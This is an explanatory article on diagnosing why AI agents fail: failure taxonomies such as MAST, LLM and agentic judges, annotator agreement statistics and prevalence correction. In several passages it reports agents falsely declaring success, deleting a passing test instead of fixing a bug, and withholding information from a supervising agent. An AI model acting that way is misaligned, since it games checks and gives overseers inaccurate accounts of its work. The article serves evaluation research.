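# Explaining why AI agents fail: fixed failure categories and free-form agentic judges

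## Agents, trajectories and what it means to explain a failure

An AI agent is a language model equipped to carry out a task over many steps. It searches files, runs commands, clicks through websites or queries databases, and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that each end with a check, and publish the share of tasks that an agent passes. The check shows whether the agent passed, but not why it failed. To find the reason, somebody has to go through the record of the run, which is slow. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report in *AGENTRX* that their annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per failed run on average, or nearly 43 hours for 115 runs. Developers therefore hand much of the reading to other language models. Some give the model a fixed list of failure categories and count the labels it assigns. Others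 let the model investigate each run with tools and write an explanation in its own words.

### The parts of a run

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or "scaffold"), turns that text into action. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness by four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the context window, the text the model can take in at once; and controls such as limits and checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A failed run may therefore reflect a weakness in either. The evaluation harness is separate software that starts the runs, records them and applies the grading.

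A run's trajectory, or trace, is the full record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final result. For coding agents, *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) divides each step into a thought, a short statement of what the agent is doing, an action and an observation, which is the tool's output. The 102 failed coding runs in its benchmark contain more than 5,000 steps and about 30 million characters, or roughly 300,000 characters per run, the length of a short novel.

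A trajectory may be incomplete because it normally contains what the harness passed to the model, which can be less than what the tool produced. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured the difference in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from operating-system logs. Over 720 runs, the harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before passing them to the model, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. If a log stores only the shortened text, the rest cannot be recovered from it.

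The verifier determines whether the run succeeded. In coding, it is usually a set of tests that the agent cannot see. In other tasks, it may compare an answer with a reference, inspect the final state of a machine or use another language model. It normally checks the outcome rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

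### What a pass rate leaves out

The pass rate is the share of runs that the verifier accepts, so each run counts only as a pass or a fail, and very different failures get the same score. A report may be missing because the computation was too hard, or because the agent did the computation but stopped before saving the file. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, use this case to show that one outcome can call for different repairs. Two failures that both score zero can also differ in severity. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, contrast a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code's history.

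Changes in the average score are no easier to interpret. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), written by two Google engineers, describes developers who see a benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why. The fault is not always obvious from the run itself either. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it breaks, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes, and carry a wrong decision forward until the tests expose it many steps later.

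Sometimes a benchmark records a failure when the agent has not failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the verifier had rejected a valid result. In 4.7%, the cause was a task defect, which is a fault in the task or its environment that makes a sound run count as a failure. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it does not estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

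Task defects can account for most of an agent's failures. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. An explanation that attributed the original failures purely to gaps in the model's ability would have been mostly wrong.

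### An invented run

The following run is invented, though nothing in it is exotic. A coding agent receives a repository and a bug report about dates.

1. The agent reads the task. The function `parse_date` turns "03/04/2026" into 4 March, but the project writes the day first and expects 3 April.
2. It searches the repository for `parse_date`. There are 64 matches. The harness passes on the first 50, with a bare note that it has cut the output. The live function, in `src/utils/dates.py`, is among the 14 missing matches.
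3. The agent opens `src/legacy/dates.py`, which holds a deprecated copy of the function, one that the application no longer uses. A comment at the top of the file marks it as deprecated, but the agent reads only the function.
4. It edits the deprecated copy so that the day comes first.
5. It writes a quick check that imports the copy it has just edited. The check passes.
6. It declares success, and the run ends.

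The hidden tests call the live function, which still returns 4 March. They fail, and the verifier records a zero.

Real systems make cuts much like the one in step 2. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that caps search output at 50 matches and 30,000 characters. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) found notices of truncated output in 367 of the 600 public coding-agent runs they sampled, although fewer than 1% of individual tool outputs had one.

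### Four questions in one

Someone who asks why an agent failed may be asking what kind of failure it was, at which step it began, what caused it, or what change would prevent it. For the date-parsing run, each of these questions has a different reasonable answer.

The kind of failure is a name from a failure taxonomy, which is a list of categories. Barke and colleagues use nine categories, including "misinterpretation of tool output", which would fit an agent that treats part of a search result as the whole. Dong and colleagues have a category for missed or incorrect verification, which a reviewer who concentrates on step 5 could reasonably choose. A developer can use these names to count how often each type of failure occurs, but couldn't tell from "incorrect verification" that there were two copies of a function.

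Failure attribution means finding the step, agent or component responsible for a failure. A run can contain several mistakes, so an annotator needs a rule for choosing among them. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, marked 841 errors in 148 trajectories, an average of more than five per trajectory. The last visible error is a poor choice because the root cause may occur much earlier. In a study of failed customer-service runs in banking, *AgentTether* (2026) located the root cause a median of four required steps before the symptom, and in one case 26 steps before it.

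Which step counts as the one where a run went wrong depends on the rule used to identify it. Wang and colleagues adopt a counterfactual rule from earlier work. A step is decisive if replacing it, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would have turned failure into success, and the rule selects the earliest decisive step. Taken literally, this can select a very early step. In the invented run, a narrower search at step 2 would have found the live function, but so would a lucky guess at step 1. Their instructions to annotators are stricter and count a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, which points to step 3, or perhaps step 4. Barke and colleagues instead look for the first failure from which the agent does not recover, and they show a run in which an earlier dataset had marked an error that the agent later recovered from.

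Even if everyone agrees on step 3, the step number does not identify the cause. The agent may have opened the wrong file because the harness cut the search, because the note about the cut gave no advice, because the maintainers had left a dead copy in the project, or because the agent tends to accept the first plausible match. These conditions worked together, and the cut alone may not have been enough. When Sehgal and colleagues restored a similar defect in a controlled experiment, their agent still found the culprit in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 with the defect repaired, though it made 28% more tool calls. They concluded that such a cut does harm where the agent has no other route to the answer. The agent in the invented run had other routes, such as following the application's imports, but took none of them.

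In 30 randomly chosen failed runs, Wang and colleagues corrected the step that their annotators had blamed and let the agent continue from there. All 30 then succeeded. This is good evidence that the blamed step helped cause the failure, but, as they acknowledge, it does not prove that the step was the only cause.

A remedy also doesn't have to remove the cause. If the agent had run the project's tests at step 5, it might well have caught the mistake even with the search limit in place. The maintainers could delete the deprecated copy, and the harness developer could raise the cap or improve the note. There is some evidence that improving the note would help. Kumar and Pandey found that agents narrowed their search in 76.9% of cases after a notice that advised them how to recover, compared with 44.0% after one without such advice. Only 50 notices lacked advice, and the two kinds were not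 assigned at random, so the difference is only suggestive.

Huang and colleagues try to keep most of this information in their definition of a failure explanation, which has four fields: the wrong or omitted action, the point in the task where it occurred, the condition that triggered it, and a corrective action. For the invented run, an entry might record that the agent edited a function without checking that the application uses it, and that this happened between the search and the edit. The trigger would be a search that returns more matches than the harness shows, and the corrective action would be to narrow the search and follow the imports before editing. A developer can act on this explanation and test it by giving the agent a different task with the same trigger.

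### Two methods

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a trajectory, usually in one call, and returns a verdict or labels. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it, such as instructions or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can use only x, C and what the model learned in training.

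The standard method builds on such a judge. People read a sample of failed runs, draw up a taxonomy (the best-known is MAST) and write a codebook with definitions, examples and exclusion rules for each category. They label a sample by hand and treat these labels, called the gold set, as the correct answers. They then adjust the judge's instructions until its labels match the gold set well enough, and run this calibrated judge over thousands of trajectories to count the failures in each category. The method mainly shows what kinds of failure occurred and how often. For the invented run, the judge might return "incorrect verification", which would add one to that category's count.

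The alternative is an agentic judge, which works in several steps with tools and can look for evidence that nobody supplied. You et al. call a judge agentic only if at least one step obtains evidence, verifies something specific or reassesses a judgment in light of another check, and the result feeds into later steps. Extra calls and votes among copies of the same judge do not qualify. In the method discussed here, the judge ends with a free-form explanation, written in its own words instead of chosen from a list. Given the repository as well as the trajectory, it could repeat the search from step 2 without the cap, find the second copy and check which copy the application imports. Its report could address all four questions, but prose reports from a thousand runs can't be tallied without further work, and a fluent report may be wrong.

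The two methods differ in both how the judge gathers evidence and what form its answer takes. These can vary independently, since an agentic judge can choose from a fixed list and a single LLM call can produce free text. The system of Barke and colleagues lies in between. It generates constraints that a correct run should satisfy, checks them step by step, and passes the violations to an LLM judge that picks one critical step and one category. If one method outperforms the other, a further comparison is needed to show which difference was responsible.

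### Measuring agreement

Both methods lean on human judgment as the standard of comparison, so it matters how far two people agree with each other. Raw agreement, the share of runs on which they give the same answer, flatters them when one answer is much more common, because two reviewers who nearly always say "no" will agree often whatever they have read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

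Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 100 runs shows a verification failure. Both say yes on 10 runs and both say no on 80. Only the first says yes on 5 runs, and only the second on the other 5. They agree on 90 runs, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each reviewer says yes 15 times and no 85 times. If their answers were independent, both would say yes with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and both would say no with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so chance agreement is 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

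The same 90% can yield quite different values:

| Both yes | Both no | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 90 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the reviewers never agree on a positive case, and kappa falls below zero. Statisticians call high raw agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to outcomes that are very common or to a reviewer who strongly favours one answer. Failure categories are prone to it because many are rare. A rare category with a kappa of 0.61 and a common one with a kappa of 0.80 may have the same raw agreement, and readers need the underlying counts to check.

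## The standard pipeline, from reading traces to counting failures

The best-known failure taxonomy for agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Cemri, Pan and colleagues built it by the standard method in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They wanted to know why multi-agent systems, which divide a task among several agents that send one another messages, often did little better than a single agent.

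ChatDev, one of the systems in the study, imitates a software company. Separate agents play the chief executive, the chief technology officer, a programmer and a reviewer, and they produce a program by talking to each other. ChatDev solved a quarter of the programming tasks that the researchers gave it. These early runs used GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The failure rates are therefore out of date, but developers still follow the study's procedure.

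### Reading the traces

The team took its method from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. Researchers who use it must draw their categories from the material rather than begin with a hypothesis to test.

The work starts with theoretical sampling, which means choosing cases for their variety. Cemri and colleagues began with five systems that differed in purpose and organisation, and gave each one the kind of tasks its developers had designed it for. In the next step, open coding, annotators marked the passages in a trace where something went wrong and gave each a short label, or code. In the date-parsing run, an annotator might attach "edited a file without checking that anything uses it" to step 4. Annotators compared each new code with the existing ones to decide whether the problem was already covered, a step known as constant comparison.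 They also wrote memos of their observations and shared them with one another. They stopped at saturation, the point where further traces brought no new insight, and grouped the codes into failure modes and the modes into broader categories.

Six experts worked through more than 150 traces in this way, each spending more than 20 hours. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines. If each expert spent 20 hours and only one person read each trace, they had about 48 minutes per trace and would have had to read about 300 lines a minute. They must have skimmed much of the text unless they spent far longer than 20 hours each.

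Saturation means only that more traces from these systems stopped yielding new codes, so a different kind of agent could still fail in new ways. Cemri and colleagues also excluded some failures they saw. For example, they left out agents repeating the same text over and over, because this also happens in a single call to a language model and has nothing to do with several agents working together. They state that they do not claim to cover every possible failure pattern.

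### Fourteen failure modes

The finished taxonomy has 14 modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; step repetition; loss of conversation history; unawareness of termination conditions |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset; failure to ask for clarification; task derailment; information withholding; ignoring another agent's input; mismatch between reasoning and action |
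| Task verification | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

In an example of the first mode in the table, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game in which players type moves in standard chess notation, such as "Qd4". ChatDev disobeyed the task specification by producing a game that took pairs of coordinates instead.

In one run, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read the documentation, which asks for a phone number as the username, but tried the email address anyway. It then told the supervisor only that the credentials were wrong. Cemri and colleagues label this information withholding, and they also fault the supervisor for failing to ask for clarification. One short exchange can therefore receive two labels, and a trace can receive many.

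The verification group covers systems that have no checking step and systems that check badly. In another chess task, ChatDev's verifier agent checked that the code compiled but never ran the program or compared it with the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues argue against putting every failure in this last group, even though a perfect checker would have caught them all. They regard verification as the last line of defence and want the diagnosis to include the earlier faults as well. As a result, an annotator can defend several labels for the same run. In the date-parsing example, "no or incomplete verification" fits because the agent never ran the project's tests, and "incorrect verification" fits because its own check imported the wrong file.

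### Getting three annotators to agree

Definitions that seem clear to the people who wrote them can still be ambiguous in use, so three annotators independently labelled the same five traces in each round, marking each failure mode as present or absent. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, so the team averaged it across the pairs.

In the first round, kappa was only 0.24. The three annotators then went back over the five traces until they agreed on every mode in each one, rewriting definitions and splitting, merging, adding or deleting modes as they went. They tested the revised list on five new traces and reached a kappa of 0.92, then on another five and reached 0.84. The paper puts forward the mean of those last two results, 0.88.

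The annotators were right to use new traces each time, because otherwise they would have repeated the answers they had just settled. But the same three people had worked out the definitions together, so their agreement shows that they had come to share an understanding of the categories. It's weaker evidence that someone with only the written codebook would apply them the same way.

The sample is also very small. The three rounds cover 15 traces in total, and the 0.88 comes from ten of them. A single overall kappa doesn't show how well the annotators agreed on each mode, and the rarest mode made up only 1.57% of the failures in the team's first count, so it may hardly have appeared in those ten traces. The list of modes was also still changing. A workshop abstract on the same project, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, has 18 modes in four groups. The annotators used 18 modes in the first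 round and 17 in the next two, and moved to the final 14 only afterwards, so the 0.88 was measured on a slightly longer list than the published one.

In a later check, Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 for agreement among human annotators who applied the taxonomy to systems that weren't used to build it. This is their best evidence that the definitions carry over to other multi-agent systems, but it doesn't test the judge.

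### The judge and the count

For the judge, the team used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time. The prompt contained the failure modes and their definitions, and in one version also worked examples of each. The team compared o1's labels with those that the annotators had agreed on:

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 without examples | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
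| o1 with examples | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that the annotators also gave, and recall is the share of the annotators' positive labels that the judge found. The version with examples missed nearly a quarter of the failures the annotators marked, and they had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported. Its accuracy is higher, at 94%, because accuracy also counts correct negative labels, and most modes are absent from most traces.

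The improvement from 0.58 to 0.77 was measured on a small test set. Cemri and colleagues give its size as ten traces in one passage, but in another they point to the third round, which had five. Five traces and 17 modes make 85 yes-or-no decisions, and the published scores fit a test of that size in which the annotators had marked 13 failures. With examples, o1 would have found ten of the 13 and raised two false alarms, compared with eight found and four false alarms without examples. These counts reproduce every score in the table except one, a precision of 0.67 where the paper has 0.68. If these counts are right, the whole improvement came from four decisions, or eight if the test covered ten traces.

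The team judged that the version with examples was reliable and used it to label the remaining traces. In the first count, over 151 traces, system design accounted for 37.2% of the failures, and the other two groups for 31.4% each. These percentages are shares of all labels, so they don't show what proportion of runs had a verification failure. The groups tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.52. A count of labels can't distinguish a run with three independent faults from a run in which one fault led to the other two.

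The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces from seven systems. The judge checks each trace for 14 modes, which produces almost 23,000 labels, but its published test covered at most ten traces. Its misses and false alarms affect the totals unless someone uses human labels to correct for them.

### Repairs based on the categories

A diagnosis should help someone fix the system, and the team tried this on ChatDev. The traces showed the chief product officer agent ending discussions with the chief executive before the two had dealt with all the requirements. One repair changed the prompts so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and told the verifier to look for edge cases specific to the task. The other replaced ChatDev's single pass through its phases with a loop that revised the program until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review comment had been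 addressed, up to a maximum number of rounds.

ChatDev's task success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the new prompts and to 40.6% with the new order of work. The test had only 32 tasks, so these gains amount to three and five more tasks solved than the original eight. On HumanEval, an easier coding benchmark where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, neither repair added as much as two percentage points.

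The team also tried two repairs on a mathematics system built with AG2, a framework for multi-agent programs, and ran each configuration six times on 200 problems. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A redesign with a separate problem solver, coder and verifier raised accuracy by about as much with GPT-4o, but by less than one point with GPT-4, a gain that was not statistically significant.

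These experiments make it plausible that reading traces and naming recurrent faults leads developers to useful changes, but they do not isolate what the taxonomy contributed. The improved ChatDev also did more review, which might have raised its score regardless of what prompted the change, and no comparison group of developers repaired the system without the categories. Cemri and colleagues consider the gains modest and conclude that such systems need deeper design changes.

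### MAST on IT operations agents

IBM researchers and the Berkeley team later applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They used *ITBench*, an IBM benchmark that started with 102 scenarios. In some of these, the agent acts as a site reliability engineer, who keeps online services running and has to work out from logs and measurements why one has failed. The first agents resolved 11.4% of these site reliability scenarios. Scores have risen since, but in May 2026 frontier models still scored below 50% on tasks of this type in Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026).

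Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled 310 traces from one agent design running on three models. They scored the agent by recall, the share of the correct answers that appeared among the few it was allowed to give:

| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
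| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

They take this to mean that Gemini-3-Flash tends to fail at one isolated point, while in GPT-OSS-120B a small early mismatch sets off further errors. But the number of failure modes in a trace doesn't show that one caused another, and a longer or messier trace gives a judge more opportunities to find something wrong. The labels give clearer evidence of some specific weaknesses. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation history in 24% of its traces, compared with 7% for Kimi-K2 and none for Gemini-3-Flash.

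The most useful step in the analysis is comparing failed runs with successful ones. Step repetition appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. It is often good practice on this task, because an engineer waiting for a service to recover will check the same measurement several times. Someone who counted failure modes only in the failed runs could have mistaken repetition for a leading cause of failure.

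Sebin and colleagues divide the modes into "fatal" ones, after which a run seldom succeeds, and recoverable ones. They call incorrect verification fatal, and it was the mode that most clearly separated Gemini-3-Flash's failures from its successes. But their closing list puts it among the recoverable modes, on the grounds that the system does verify, but poorly. They also illustrate it with agents that declare success without checking at all, which sounds more like MAST's separate category of no or incomplete verification. The definition of inter-agent misalignment is also wider than in the original study, and now includes how an agent deals with its environment. The group can therefore be applied to an agent that works alone, but its totals no longer measure the same thing.

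For Gemini-3-Flash, Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring an external check, such as a cleared alert, before the agent may finish. For Kimi-K2, they suggest using ordinary code to decide when a run ends. Both suggestions are sensible, but the researchers report no trial of either on ITBench and support them with gains from earlier work on other systems. They also give 15.6% as the largest gain from prompt changes, although in the ChatDev experiment that gain came from changing the order of work. They give no figure for how well the labels on the 310 new traces match human judgment.

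### What the pipeline assumes

A developer who treats the final counts as an account of why agents fail relies on four assumptions:

- The categories cover the failures that occur in the new traces.
- Each category means the same thing in every system, so that counts from different systems are comparable.
- Competent reviewers who read the same run will converge on one answer.
- Agreement on a small labelled sample carries over to the thousands of traces that nobody reads.

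## Calibrating a judge against human labels

Cemri and colleagues tested their judge on at most ten traces before using it to label the rest of their collection. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared their judge's labels with human labels on 182 failed runs and published the results for each category, so readers can see how the judge's mistakes affect the final counts.

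Harbor is a software library that puts many benchmarks into one format. The failure analysis covers three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks they rarely solved. Each model ran both in its developer's own harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI) and in Terminus-2, which works with all three.

The researchers built the categories from a sample of failed runs. Claude Opus 4.7 read each trajectory and wrote one sentence on the root cause of the failure, for example that the agent had deleted a passing test instead of fixing the bug. The researchers clustered these sentences, merged near-duplicates and defined each category. Human annotators then labelled a separate sample, marking whether each category matched and citing evidence from the trajectory.

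The paper's main text and its appendix give different figures for this work:

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Runs labelled by people | 200 | 182 |
| Annotators | Two | Two panels of three |
| Categories | 12 | 18 candidates (16 in one passage), of which 12 kept |
| Runs labelled by the judge | 6,028 | 5,898 |

The rows of the results table add up to yet another total, 5,889. These gaps are too small to change the findings, but the appendix is the better source because only it has the counts for each category.

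### Settling the gold labels

Two people who label the same runs separately will disagree on some of them, but tuning a judge requires a single answer for each label. A team can discuss the disagreements until they resolve them, take the majority label, or count a label as positive if any annotator marked it positive.

Cemri and colleagues resolved disagreements between annotators through discussion, as did Im (2026) in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a study of customer-service agents. Two annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 conversations: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with company policy, and whether it changed the database only when it should have. They disagreed on 80 of the 360 answers, which they settled in a meeting, recording a reason for each. Discussion can bring up evidence that one person overlooked, but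 the more confident person may also simply prevail. Im, who was one of the two annotators, kept the original answers and repeated the analysis without the 80 disputed ones. The main comparisons held, except that the ranking of the evaluators on policy compliance changed.

A team can get majority labels with less work by having two people label each case and asking a third to break the tie only when they disagree. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test a judge that decides whether an agent's question is relevant to its task. A majority vote filters out one person's mistakes, but it also discards a real failure that only one careful reader noticed.

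Shi and colleagues counted a category as present if any annotator on either panel marked it. They argue that one person who can quote evidence from the trajectory is enough. This is reasonable for long trajectories, where it is easy to miss things, but it also adds every false alarm to the gold set.

The rule for combining the two panels' labels affects both how common a category appears and how well a judge scores. For example, the category "Hidden-Test Regression" covers runs in which the agent ran tests that came with the task and saw them pass, but the hidden tests failed. The first panel marked 22 runs and the second marked 14, and their kappa of 0.755 implies that all 14 were among the 22. Counting runs marked by either panel puts the category at 12.1% of the sample, while counting only runs marked by both puts it at 7.7%. A judge that reproduced the smaller set perfectly would have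 a recall of only 64% against the larger one.

In three categories, the published gold count is lower than one panel's own count (21 against 27 for "Unverified Claim"), which the union rule alone cannot produce. Shi and colleagues left out runs where they could not parse the judge's answer, and that may explain the difference.

### What a category definition contains

Each definition has a sentence that describes the failure, a decision procedure, and exclusions that send borderline cases to a neighbouring category. The invented date-parsing run shows how these work together. The procedure for "Wrong Target / Layer" has three steps:

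1. Identify the place the task needed the agent to change. Here it is the live function in `src/utils/dates.py`.
2. Identify where the agent made its change. It edited the deprecated copy in `src/legacy/dates.py`.
3. Record a match if the change could not have affected the behaviour under test. The hidden tests never call the deprecated copy, so it could not.

The definition lists a fix in a deprecated or unused module as a typical case. Its exclusions don't apply here, since they cover an agent that edits the right file with faulty logic, which belongs under "Algorithmic Bug".

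The run also matches "False Success Claim", which requires a sign of success that the agent produced itself, a declaration that the task is complete, and a score of zero. The agent wrote a quick check, saw it pass and declared success, but the hidden tests failed. If the agent had run and passed tests supplied with the project, the exclusions would have moved the run to "Hidden-Test Regression". If it had run no check, or only checked the syntax, the run would have been an "Unverified Claim".

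The two matching labels describe different moments in the run, the edit at step 4 and the check at step 5, and the scheme allows both. Neither records that the harness had cut the search results.

### Fourteen rounds of tuning

The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, also one of the three models under study. For each run, it received the task's instructions, the verifier's code and output, a reference solution, the environment setup, the full trajectory and the definitions of 12 categories. It returned up to three categories, with a citation for each. The team compared these labels with the gold set, edited only the category definitions in the prompt, and ran the judge again, 14 times in all.

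The team found that they had to edit one definition at a time, because tightening one category's definition moves runs into another category. For example, when they tightened "False Success Claim" along with an unrelated category, runs moved into "Unverified Claim". When several definitions change in the same round, it is hard to tell which edit changed the labels.

Shi and colleagues also tried a separate yes-or-no call for each category, which did worse than the joint prompt despite taking 12 times as many calls. They believe the joint prompt pushes the model to choose an answer because the categories compete for places on the shortlist, whereas the model tends to answer "no match" when it judges each category alone. They don't publish scores for the separate calls, so the size of the difference is unknown.

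Longer instructions could also reduce the judge's agreement with the gold set. For "Agent Timeout", a short definition gave a kappa of 0.48. With an elaborate instruction to rank timeouts above other categories, the judge never chose the category and kappa fell to zero. Something similar may have happened with "Unverified Claim", which lists eight alternatives to rule out first. The two panels agreed well on it (kappa 0.81), but the judge used it only once, compared with 21 cases in the gold set. The team doesn't report trying a shorter version.

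The final judge reached a pooled kappa of 0.51 against the gold set, compared with 0.66 between the two human panels. Shi and colleagues treat 0.66 as the ceiling, but it covers all 18 candidate categories, including six that the judge never had to apply. Counts rebuilt from the published figures give a kappa between the panels of about 0.75 for the other 12, so the judge fell short of human agreement by about 0.24 rather than 0.15.

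Even the 0.51 is probably an overestimate, because the team tuned and scored the judge on the same 182 runs. Fourteen rounds of edits will have fitted the judge to some quirks of that sample. The usual safeguard is to hold out part of the gold set for the final scoring. The team also made the edits after the annotators had finished, so the judge's final definitions cannot exactly match the wording the annotators applied.

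### The categories that dropped out

The team removed six of the 18 candidates because the panels' kappa for them was below 0.5. The first panel had never used three of the six: "Insufficient Web Research", "Premature Termination" and "Wrong Output Location". The first panel marked "Calculation Mismatch" in 22 runs and the second marked it in seven. For "Rule Inference Error", the counts were two and eight.

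The sixth was "Specification–Verification Mismatch", for runs in which the agent's work follows a sensible reading of the instructions but the verifier enforces a requirement missing from them. One panel marked 16 runs and the other marked 34. Their kappa of 0.32 implies that both marked about ten of the same runs, so at least one panel marked about 40 of the 182. Under the union rule, the category would have been about as common as wrong factual answers, the largest category that was kept.

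Dropping a label that people can't apply consistently is defensible, but the failures it described still occur. The same paper reports that reviewers selecting the 82 difficult tasks in Harbor-Index rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Several tasks from AA-LCR, a benchmark of questions on long documents, had a wrong reference answer, while all 16 combinations of model and harness had independently given the same correct answer. In four tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark set in a simulated environment, the agent had to wait for an event that the software never triggered, and one agent waited for 36 hours.

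A judge without a category for task defects will probably assign the failures they cause to another category. For example, a correct short answer that differs from a faulty reference looks just like a wrong factual answer. The rejection rate of a third doesn't apply to the roughly 6,000 judged runs, because an automated audit had already cut the candidate tasks from 1,311 to 307 before people reviewed them. Still, some of the failures attributed to agents in the final breakdown were probably caused by faulty tasks. The task reviewers also had better evidence than the annotators, because they could compare up to 18 attempts at the same task. A wrong reference answer is much easier to notice when every model's answer contradicts it than in a single trajectory.

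Six more categories had a kappa below 0.5 when the team compared the judge with the gold set, and the published breakdown combines them under "Others". They include both labels for the date-parsing run, so a developer who looked up that run would find it under "Others". "False Success Claim" had a kappa of 0.44. "Wrong Target / Layer" had a kappa of −0.01, although the two panels had agreed on it perfectly. The gold set contained only two cases of it, and the judge marked two different runs.

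The results table also departs from the stated threshold by reporting "Algorithmic Bug" separately, despite a kappa of 0.37, and putting "Plan Over Implementation", which had a kappa of 0.50, under "Others". This matters because Shi and colleagues name algorithmic bugs as one of the three dominant kinds of failure, along with wrong factual answers and hidden-test regressions.

### From labels to prevalence

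The simplest way to estimate a failure's prevalence (how common it is) is to take the share of runs that the judge labels with it. This is accurate only if the judge's misses and false alarms cancel out. A better estimate uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of runs with the failure that the judge labels. Specificity is the share of runs without the failure that it leaves unlabelled.

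The labelled runs are a mixture of true cases that the judge found and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a sample that people have labelled.

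Suppose a failure mode occurs in 5% of runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.77 (the recall of the MAST judge) and a specificity of 0.95. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 have the failure, and the judge flags 38.5 of them on average. It also flags 5% of the other 950, which adds 47.5 false alarms. The observed share is therefore 8.6%, and more than half of the flags are wrong. The correction recovers the true figure: (0.086 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.036 / 0.72 = 0.05.

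The same judge distorts rare and common failures in opposite directions:

| True share | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 8.6% |
| 18% | 18.0% |
| 40% | 33.8% |

In uncorrected counts, a failure that is 40 times as common as another appears only about six times as common. This makes an agent's problems look more evenly spread than they are, and a developer may spend time on a category that consists mostly of false alarms.

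Shi and colleagues report uncorrected shares, but their published kappas allow a rough correction for the three dominant categories. Assuming that all 182 runs counted, the number of runs that both the judge and the gold set marked can be worked out from each kappa. The reported share here is the average over the six combinations of model and harness:

| Category | Gold cases | Judge's labels | In both | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported share | Corrected share |
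|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Factual Answer | 37 | 49 | 33 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 25.5% | 19% |
| Algorithmic Bug | 28 | 35 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 18.7% | 14% |
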